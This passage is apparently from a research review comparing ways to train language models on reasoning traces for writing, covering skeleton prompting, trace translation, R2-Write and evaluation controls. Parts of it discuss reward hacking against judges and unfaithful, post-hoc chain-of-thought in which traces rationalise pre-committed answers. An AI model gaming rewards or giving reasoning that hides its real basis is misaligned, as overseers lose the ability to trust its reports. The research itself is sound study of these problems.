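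The evidence that suppression increases dependence on the ending is not very strong, and much weaker than the evidence that suppression leaves most of that dependence in place. On Qwen3-8B, the increase was less than a quarter as large on the paper's scaled version of the measure. An earlier measure also showed an increase, but most of it disappeared when the researchers recalibrated that measure. The advice for developers is the same in both cases, because a trace that no longer mentions the ending may still rely on it.

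### Planning with a skeleton

Peng and colleagues' alternative, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR), gives the model something to follow instead of something to avoid. The model first reads the prompt and the output and writes a skeleton of 6 to 12 numbered steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as PLAN, INFR (inference), BRCH (compare alternatives) or BTRK (backtrack), and a short description of the operation without its result. "Calculate the ratio" is allowed and "calculate 0.5" is not. For Hiro, a skeleton might begin:

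1. PLAN: work out what the god's warning leads a reader to expect
2. BRCH: compare ways in which a shortcut could go wrong
3. INFR: pick a consequence that follows from the shortcut
4. EVAL: check that an early scene prepares for it

The model then writes one paragraph of reasoning for each step. The skeleton can carry little information about the output. Each tag is one of eight, so it holds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the tags in a ten-step skeleton hold at most 30 bits, plus anything the descriptions reveal. This limit doesn't apply to the finished trace, because the model still sees the output while it writes the paragraphs. Whether the method works therefore has to be measured. All three scores fell, with trajectory anchoring dropping to 0.23 and probabilistic anchoring to 0.046.

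To test the effect on students, the researchers had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write traces for 100,000 prompts and fine-tuned several models on them. In a further variant, SSR-D, they first fine-tuned the trace-writing model to produce skeletons reliably. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training traces | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench 3 | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
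| no training | not given | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| no special instruction | 50.8 | 76.4 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| suppression | 51.5 | 77.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| suppression with a threat | 52.8 | 78.3 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 82.6 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 86.1 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Skeletons helped on every benchmark. Suppression helped a little on the two that test chat and emotional understanding, but hurt on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation.

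The paper's headline claim is a gain of up to 10 points over suppression, but gaps that large occur only on AIME, where all the trained models did far worse than the untrained one. The largest gap over plain suppression is 8.6 points in the main chat results and 9.6 in a smaller experiment with 16,000 prompts, tested on ArenaHard. The fall on AIME can't be attributed to rationalisation alone, because the training prompts contained little comparable mathematics and the paper reports no AIME result for a student trained on ordinary traces for the same prompts.

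The smaller ArenaHard experiment includes such a comparison. Students trained on ordinary attempts by Qwen3-Max, with the trace written before the response, scored 45.2, or 46.7 when the model kept the best of three attempts. Traces written backwards without special instructions gave 44.0, even though they were paired with the more refined responses. SSR gave 48.2 and SSR-D 55.1. A developer with a strong teacher therefore gains nothing here from plain reconstruction, and prompted skeletons (SSR) add 1.5 points over the best-of-three score.

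The much larger gain from SSR-D is harder to interpret. Its trace-writing model had learned from examples built on Qwen3-Max's reasoning, so some of the gain may be ordinary distillation. The paper also describes the student as learning to predict the skeleton from both the prompt and the output, which is puzzling because the student has no output when it is in use.

### Translating backward traces into forward ones

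*CoTranslator* trains a second model to rewrite answer-conditioned traces, on the assumption that they will be flawed. For about 35,700 mathematics problems, Tang and colleagues paired two traces from one teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The teacher wrote the first with the answer in view, under a suppression instruction, and the second from the problem alone. The researchers kept a pair only if the second trace ended in the right answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the translator, learned to produce the second trace from the first.

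The translator isn't given the problem or the answer separately, so its only input is the reasoning trace. Once trained, it rewrote answer-conditioned traces for all 285,500 problems in the dataset, and student models trained on the rewritten traces. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Rejection sampling means training on forward traces that reached the right answer.

| Student | Rejection sampling | CoTranslator | Suppression | SSR |
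|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.21 | 27.49 | 21.67 | 7.68 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.06 | 39.24 | 36.90 | 12.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35.59 | 30.52 | 28.65 | 9.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.28 | 36.05 | 34.67 | 12.41 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.36 | 32.22 | 31.88 | 9.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 39.47 | 31.99 | 31.26 | 10.07 |

For the smallest base model, translation matched rejection sampling. For the other five students, it scored 4 to 8 points lower, and for the two Qwen2.5 models it barely improved on suppression. Adding a threat to the suppression prompt lowered every student's score by 2 to 5 points.

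Translation helped most when the original traces were bad. With Kimi-K3 as the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base scored only 7.44 with suppression, but 26.17 when the same traces were translated. Kimi-K3 tended to state the answer early and to mention the instruction to hide it. The translator was trained only on DeepSeek's traces, so it may have replaced much of Kimi-K3's reasoning with reasoning in DeepSeek's style.

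The translator had to be trained on the pairs to improve the traces. In a separate test on half the problems, the student's score fell from 17.63 to 7.39 when the same 4B model rewrote the traces without paired training, and rose to 23.44 when the model had that training. Doubling or quadrupling the number of pairs didn't improve the result further, and a 1.7B translator made the traces worse.

Tang and colleagues also measured how surprising each trace was to a teacher given only the problem. Translated traces were the least surprising of the methods compared. The perplexity search leaves out this quantity, so translation seems to reduce the mismatch directly.

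Evidence from outside mathematics is weaker. The average score across three science benchmarks rose by 4 to 5 points, but almost all of the gain came from one of them, and the 8B student lost 6 points on another.

The method is harder to apply to stories because a trace written from the prompt alone leads to a different story. A model could get around this by writing a plan and then a story, then reading the story and working backward to a second plan. Both plans would belong to the same story, so pairing them wouldn't require a checkable answer. A translator trained on such pairs could then rewrite backward plans for human-written stories into the style of forward ones. Tang and colleagues didn't try this, and their translator might work poorly on human prose that differs from the model's own.

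### Why skeletons helped with chat and failed at mathematics

SSR was the best prompting method in Peng and colleagues' study but by far the worst method in *CoTranslator*. Tang and colleagues say this is because its inventors designed it for following instructions and it performs poorly on reasoning data.

The length of the traces may explain this. SSR prompts the model to write one short paragraph per step, and the resulting traces averaged about 350 tokens in Peng and colleagues' main analysis. That is enough to plan a reply to a chat message. The forward traces Lee and colleagues collected for mathematics had a median length of nearly 25,000 characters, because solving a hard problem involves many failed attempts. A model that learns to stop after ten short paragraphs no longer does the searching that made it good at mathematics.

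If this is right, the two findings are compatible, and the choice depends on how much trial and error the task needs. A short story or advice resembles the chat data. A research report that has to reconcile conflicting sources may need longer traces than this kind of skeleton allows. Neither study tested long-form writing.

### Reading such a trace as evidence

People also read traces to learn how an output was produced. They can't learn this about a human author from a reconstructed trace, because the doubts and discarded ideas in it are invented. The trace shows one way of arriving at the story, which may still be useful for teaching.

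The student, by contrast, writes its traces before its answer, but they could still have no effect on that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one that is fixed before the model's reasoning begins, and several recent studies have looked for such answers inside ordinary reasoning models.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model would call an outside tool. In some cases, the classifier could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to push the decision the other way, the behaviour flipped in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning trace often contained arguments for the new choice rather than against it.

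Task difficulty makes a large difference. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measured how much earlier the answer could be recovered from the model than from reading its trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond, so on hard questions the answer could be recovered from the trace almost as early as from the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) found a decision that formed late. Three quarters of the way through the trace, a classifier could predict the decision hardly better than from the input text alone, and accuracy became high only at the end. But a classifier applied at the end can pick up what the trace has just stated, so the late rise doesn't prove that the stated reasons were the real ones.

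*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which reasoning models were more faithful than models not trained to reason, but that test covered only one kind of misleading hint. All these experiments involve short answers or single decisions. A model can't decide all 2,000 words of a story before it starts planning, so the plan can influence more of the result, but the model could still decide the kind of ending in advance.

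Training on answer-conditioned traces also calls for caution because the student can copy their tendency to state the answer early. Lee and colleagues found that a student trained this way did so in 48.7% of its own traces without being shown the answer, compared with 36.5% for a student trained on forward traces.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuing to use traces for communication and monitoring, but not treating them as sufficient explanations without further checks. One easy check for a story is to edit the plan so that Hiro befriends the god instead of losing the fight, then have the model write the story from the edited plan. If Hiro still loses the fight, the model wasn't following the plan.

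If the story changes, the plan affects it, but the reasons given in the plan may still have no effect. DeepWriter-8B, for example, often wrote "wait" because its training traces came from prompts that asked for such phrases. To learn whether a particular "wait" contributes to a revision, the tester has to delete that sentence and see whether the model still revises its plan.

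## Comparing the routes on the same model

Studies of these methods usually differ in base model, training data, benchmark and judge, so their published scores can't be used to rank the methods. Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. After finding that thinking added little to existing models' writing, they trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, by distillation and by their own method, R2-Write, and tested the resulting models on the same benchmarks.

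### Turning a judge's feedback into reflection

R2-Write produces traces with the checking and revising that Liu and colleagues had found missing. Its prompts come from DeepWriting-20K, the dataset built with REER, and from 10,000 requests for research reports, which include retrieved web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rubric for each prompt. The researchers kept 3,000 prompts for fine-tuning and 5,000 for reinforcement learning, choosing those on which the reference output beat Qwen3-30B-A3B's by the widest margin.

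A writer model and a judge model then work through each fine-tuning prompt:

1. The writer thinks and drafts an output.
2. The judge scores the draft against the rubric and explains its faults.
3. The writer restates this feedback as its own reflection, with phrases such as "Wait, I notice that", and says how it will fix each fault.
4. The writer revises the draft and the judge scores it again. A program keeps the revision only if the score rose.
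5. The loop ends when the score reaches a target, or after three rounds.

The training trace consists of the original thinking, the whole first draft and the successful reflections, and the final version is the output. In one example from the paper, a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary has a celebrity appearance and a light show in the same square at the same time, and a reflection resolves the conflict by moving the light show to the evening.

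These traces also depend on hidden information, because the student won't have the judge's feedback. The writer is instructed never to mention that feedback, but similar instructions left most of the dependence in place in experiments by Peng and colleagues. However, the judge works from the draft and a rubric based on the prompt, so a capable student could find many of the same faults by rereading its own draft, whereas it couldn't guess the ending of someone else's story.

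In the reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek-V3.1 compares each output with a reference. It also marks every reflection in the trace. A reflection gets +1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a fix that suits the rubric, and the output carries out the fix. Otherwise it gets −1. The total is

R = 0.25 · R_output + 0.75 · R_reflection, if the output wins or ties

R = 0, if the output loses

R_output is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, and R_reflection is the average mark. Here are the rewards for five invented attempts at the Hiro story, each with two reflections:

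| Story against the reference | Reflections | R_output | R_reflection | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wins | both useful | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| ties | both useful | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| wins | one useful | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| loses | both useful | 0 | not counted | 0 |
| wins | neither useful | 1 | −1 | −0.50 |

With these weights, good reflections matter more than a good story. A winning story with two pointless reflections earns less than a losing one. Counting reflections only for stories that win or tie stops the policy from earning reward by attaching good reflections to a bad story, but the policy could still prefer a safe story that is easy to reflect on.

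### Results on Qwen3-8B

WritingBench's critic model scored the writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored translations between Chinese and English, and measured how many key points each research report covered and how many it contradicted. Higher is better for every measure except contradictions.

| Training | WritingBench | Key points covered | Key points contradicted | Report quality | Translation accuracy |
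|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.84 | 63.78 | 2.62 | 5.98 | 18.80 |
| REER's reconstructed traces | 73.10 | 60.01 | 4.89 | 6.02 | 18.62 |
| R2-Write outputs, traces removed | 76.70 | 65.72 | 2.62 | 6.60 | 20.14 |
| reinforcement learning | 78.42 | 68.84 | 2.73 | 6.86 | 19.30 |
| distillation | 78.82 | 66.37 | 2.48 | 6.60 | 21.70 |
| distillation, then reinforcement learning | 80.22 | 68.92 | 2.70 | 7.25 | 20.42 |
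| R2-Write fine-tuning | 80.71 | 70.05 | 2.33 | 7.19 | 22.70 |
| the same, then reinforcement learning on outputs only | 82.22 | 71.63 | 2.24 | 7.46 | 23.16 |
| the same, then reinforcement learning on outputs and reflections | 83.80 | 72.50 | 2.10 | 7.80 | 23.50 |

The teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 79.1 on WritingBench. As the ceiling argument predicts, the distilled student ended within 0.3 points of that score. Reinforcement learning after distillation raised the student's score to about a point above the teacher's.

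R2-Write's fine-tuned model also scored above 79.1, but the comparison with distillation doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 critiqued the drafts used to build R2-Write's traces, while the distilled student learned only from Qwen. R2-Write also kept only the revisions that scored higher. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to reflection and revision, but a stronger judge and the selection of better outputs could explain part of it. A fairer comparison would have used a student distilled from the best of several samples per prompt, chosen by the same judge.

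Distillation and reinforcement learning score too close together on WritingBench to rank without margins of error, which the paper doesn't give. They differ more on other tasks, with reinforcement learning covering more of the key points in reports and distillation giving more accurate translations. Adding reinforcement learning after distillation lowered translation accuracy from 21.70 to 20.42.

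The full method scored 83.80 on WritingBench, about two points below GPT-5's 85.87, but its translation accuracy was only 23.50, compared with 42.62 for GPT-5. Translating expert texts depends on knowledge, and none of this training adds much of it. Gudibande and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

Rewarding reflections added 1.6 points on WritingBench and shortened the traces by 20%. The reflections' own scores rose from 0.660 to 0.805 on a test called ProcessBench. But that test uses the same three criteria as the reward, so the increase shows only that the policy learned to meet them.

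### Comparing outputs or scoring them

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with four combinations of reward and algorithm, without any fine-tuning first. The WritingBench scores were:

| Reward | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| the judge scores each output | 73.42 | 75.20 |
| the judge compares it with a reference | 78.42 | 77.87 |

Having the judge compare outputs added 2.7 points under GRPO and 5.0 under PPO. Part of this gain may come from the reference itself, which also helped in the medical experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, where the judge didn't compare outputs. Giving the judge the reference in both conditions would separate the two effects.

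GRPO did better than PPO when the judge scored outputs, and PPO led by only half a point when the judge compared them. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that PPO consistently outperforms GRPO here. This experiment gives someone already using GRPO no reason to switch.

### How well reconstructed traces held up

REER had the most surprising result in the main comparison. It gained 1.3 points on WritingBench, but its reports covered fewer key points than the untrained model's and contained nearly twice as many contradictions. It did better on HelloBench, where the score rose from 71.8 to 74.9, and on DeepResearch Bench, another test of research reports, where it rose from 40.5 to 42.4.

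The paper gives two accounts of where this baseline came from. The main text describes building all the baselines on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on. The appendix describes testing open models with their official implementations. Not all of the baselines can be retrained versions of Qwen3-8B, because some have 9 or 32 billion parameters.

If Liu and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B on REER's traces, the traces added little to a model that Alibaba had already taught to reason. If they instead tested the released DeepWriter-8B, which started from a base model without that training, its small lead over Qwen3-8B is a much better result.

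Training on prompts without source documents is a more likely cause of the increase in contradictions than training on invented reasoning. LongWriter-9B, a model trained to write long texts, contradicted even more key points (5.98), and its method doesn't involve reconstructed traces.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* that the starting model matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, on half of DeepWriting-20K, and its average score across WritingBench's six domains rose from 57.7 to 68.0. They didn't train a copy on the outputs alone, so the good prose in those outputs may explain much of the gain.

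They also retested DeepWriter-8B and got lower scores than REER's paper had reported. It scored 85.6 on LongBench-Write instead of 91.3, and 77.8 on HelloBench's questions instead of 82.6. Their figures for Qwen3-8B were 85.2 and 81.4, so DeepWriter-8B's lead shrank to 0.4 points on the first benchmark, and it fell 3.6 points behind on the second. Their WritingBench scores for DeepWriter-8B are nearly identical to the published ones, which suggests that they reused those scores rather than running the benchmark again.

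Their main experiment was reinforcement learning with no judge at all. A simple version rewards the policy for writing tokens that the fine-tuned model finds probable. This favours safe, formulaic text, a fault they call triviality bias. Their correction adds reward for tokens that became more probable during fine-tuning:

r = log π_s + k · (1 − π_s)^λ · log(π_s / π_b)

Here π_s is the token's probability under the fine-tuned model, π_b is its probability before fine-tuning, and k and λ are constants. In an invented example with k = λ = 1, fine-tuning raises the probability of a common word from 0.85 to 0.90 and that of a more distinctive word from 0.05 to 0.30. The simple reward is much higher for the common word (−0.11) than for the distinctive one (−1.20). The corrected reward is −0.10 for the common word and +0.05 for the distinctive one.

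On DeepWriter-8B, the simple reward lowered the literature score from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected one raised it to 74.2. The corrected reward also raised the WritingBench average by almost four points. Someone without a judge they trust can use the corrected reward to continue training after fine-tuning with few resources, though only LLM judges have scored the results.

Peng and colleagues repeated their comparison of reconstruction and distillation with Kimi K2.5 as the teacher instead of Qwen3-Max, and the methods ranked in the same order on ArenaHard. Plain reconstruction scored 35.4, ordinary distillation 37.8, the best of three samples 39.2, and traces built from a skeleton 39.6. The teacher was also the evaluator in each case, which could favour students whose outputs resemble its own.

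A baseline in *Escaping the Verifier* comes closer to isolating the traces. Qwen2.5 models wrote their own rationales for published poems. One copy then trained on the poems alone and another on the rationales and poems together. GPT-5 rated the resulting poems from 0 to 100:

| Model size | Poems alone | Rationales and poems |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 53.7 | 35.6 |
| 3B | 57.4 | 30.8 |
| 7B | 65.4 | 57.7 |

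The rationales made results worse at every model size, though least at 7B. The models that wrote them were small and didn't search for better versions, whereas REER used a 32-billion-parameter model and did search. The result is a reason to avoid reconstructing rationales with a weak model and no search, and to run the same comparison on REER.

### Other tests on a shared model

Jiang and colleagues, who built a reward from the keywords and style of a reference response, compared more kinds of reward than any other group covered here. Except where noted in the table, they trained Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 everyday requests. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference responses. The scores are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks.

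| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| likelihood reward (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| SFT on 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Training with a random reward gained only about a point, so nearly all the improvement in the other runs came from the reward's content and not from reinforcement learning as such. With equal data, the likelihood reward, the judge and the reward model beat SFT by only 0.4 to 2.1 points. SFT with ten times as many examples beat all three, but the extra examples lowered the 3B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 60.4.

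*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with and without a rubric in the prompt. To write the rubric, Qwen3-32B lists 15 to 20 possible criteria for a request, merges them into five to eight, and describes what each level of performance looks like. It also writes five responses, and the one that best meets the rubric becomes the training example. The student receives the rubric along with the request. When the student is in use, a separate 4-billion-parameter model writes the rubric, which gives the student something like a plan.

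On WritingBench, with scores converted to a 100-point scale, Qwen3-4B started at 68.1. Ordinary SFT raised its score to 72.5, while SFT with these rubrics raised it to 81.6, higher than the 78.8 scored by the model that wrote its training examples. SFT with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step reached only 71.9. Reinforcement learning then added 4.7 points to the score of each model trained with rubrics.

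WritingBench scores each response against criteria written for the request, so a model that can guess such criteria well has an advantage. Four experts also rated the anonymised responses and preferred the trained models. The 8B model's score rose from 0.592 to 0.741 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. But the experts applied the same criteria as the LLM judges, so their ratings don't show what readers would choose without those criteria.

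The two papers also show that scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. On WritingBench, LongWriter-Zero-32B scored 80.2 in *Writer-R1* and 76.6 in R2-Write's comparison, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 82.9 and 79.0. These gaps of 3.6 and 3.9 points are larger than most of the differences between neighbouring methods in the R2-Write results. The papers used different versions of the benchmark, one with 1,000 requests and the other with more than 1,200.

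The choice of version affects whether thinking seems to help. DeepSeek-R1-0528 beat DeepSeek-V3.1 by 3.4 points in *Writer-R1* but by only 0.2 in Liu and colleagues' pilot study.

### Controls for a sound comparison

**Training with and without traces.** Fine-tuning on R2-Write's traces and final outputs gained 8.9 points, while fine-tuning on the outputs alone gained 4.9, so the traces added 4.0. Liu and colleagues report that the traces gave an average relative advantage of 10.1% across several measures, but the advantage on WritingBench was 5.2%. Each trace contains a complete first draft, so the benefit may come from writing the piece twice. Training another student model on traces that keep the draft but omit the reflections would test this.

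R2-Write's fine-tuning took 40 GPU hours and its reinforcement learning took 580. Distillation and reinforcement learning gave similar WritingBench scores, so a comparison at equal compute would favour distillation. The comparison should also match compute during use. A student that drafts and revises writes many more tokens than one that answers directly, so the direct student should be allowed several attempts, with a judge picking the best.

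**The comparison needs a judge that took no part in training.** A policy learns to produce the mistakes its training judge rewards, and the same judge will reward them again in the test. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the training judge and other models as test judges. But Claude models wrote the training rubrics and also scored several of the benchmarks, and models from one developer may favor similar answers.

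**Length control.** Judges often favour longer texts. One remedy is to fit the judge's choices with

P(new model wins) = σ(a + b · log(new length / old length))

and report σ(a), the estimated win rate at equal length. Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 1, and the new outputs are twice as long. The observed win rate is 71%, but at equal length it would be 55%.

Liu and colleagues had three experts review LLM judges' scores and explanations on 100 cases, and the experts agreed with about 90% of them. But it is easier to agree with an explanation you have just read than to reach the same score independently, and nobody read the trained models' outputs blind.

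The simplest test of diversity is to sample several stories per prompt, measure how much they differ, and compare this with how much human stories for the same prompt differ.

The table marks which of these controls each study's main comparison includes. A dash means that it doesn't include one.

| Study | Traces removed | Equal compute | Separate judge | Length | Blind readers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
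| Liu and colleagues (R2-Write) | yes | – | yes | lengths reported | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues (REER) | – | – | yes | lengths reported | – | – |
| Wang, Hou and colleagues | – | – | yes | – | – | token entropy only |
| Zhao, Zu and colleagues (*Writer-R1*) | rubrics removed | partly | yes | word counts reported | four experts | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | no traces used | equal data only | yes | on one benchmark | – | yes |
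| *Escaping the Verifier* | yes | largely | yes | reasoning only | – | – |

No study has all six. The most common gap is blind readers, which is also the most serious one for fiction.

### Choosing a route and combining several

The evidence favours different methods depending on what a developer has.

| What is at hand | Route it favours | Main failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
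| a strong teacher with visible traces | distillation | the student stops at the teacher's level and copies its habits | more examples no longer help, and stories reuse the teacher's plots and phrases |
| a judge that agrees with your readers | reinforcement learning with comparisons | reward hacking | the training judge's score rises while a second judge's falls, and outputs grow longer |
| clear criteria | R2-Write's revision loop, or a rubric reward | outputs meet the list but get worse in other ways | judges without the rubric prefer the untrained model |
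| good reference outputs only | SFT on the outputs, then reconstructed traces | the traces justify the ending instead of leading to it | the student does no better than one trained on the outputs alone |
| references and enough compute for a second model | a critic | the critic learns style instead of quality | it can't pick the better of two outputs by the policy |
| references, and prompts that largely fix the content | a likelihood reward | the policy stops reasoning | traces shrink to a few tokens |

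A developer who has several of these should start with SFT on good outputs. It is inexpensive to run, may be enough when the problem is style, and provides the control for any method tried afterward.

The next step is to fine-tune on traces, from a teacher if a suitable one exists. A few thousand examples can be enough; R2-Write used 3,000. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a system for writing research reports, found that 5% of the fine-tuning data already brought large gains on long reports, and that the gains mostly levelled off after half of the data.

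Reinforcement learning should come last, after SFT. In *RLSR* (2025), which computes its reward from reference outputs, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat SFT alone on both tests of open-ended generation, for three models and two datasets. Reinforcement learning without SFT did better on most of the classification tasks but produced worse writing.

A second judge should score samples regularly during the run, and training should stop when that judge's scores level off. Testing abilities that the reward doesn't measure is also worthwhile. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the R2-Write model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 67.8 to 64.8 during reinforcement learning, and the distilled model's fell from 66.8 to 65.5.

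The last stage is also the easiest to leave out. R2-Write's fine-tuning alone produced about three quarters of the full method's gain on WritingBench, using 6% of the full method's training GPU hours. A developer with a small budget can therefore stop after fine-tuning and spend the remaining money on readers.
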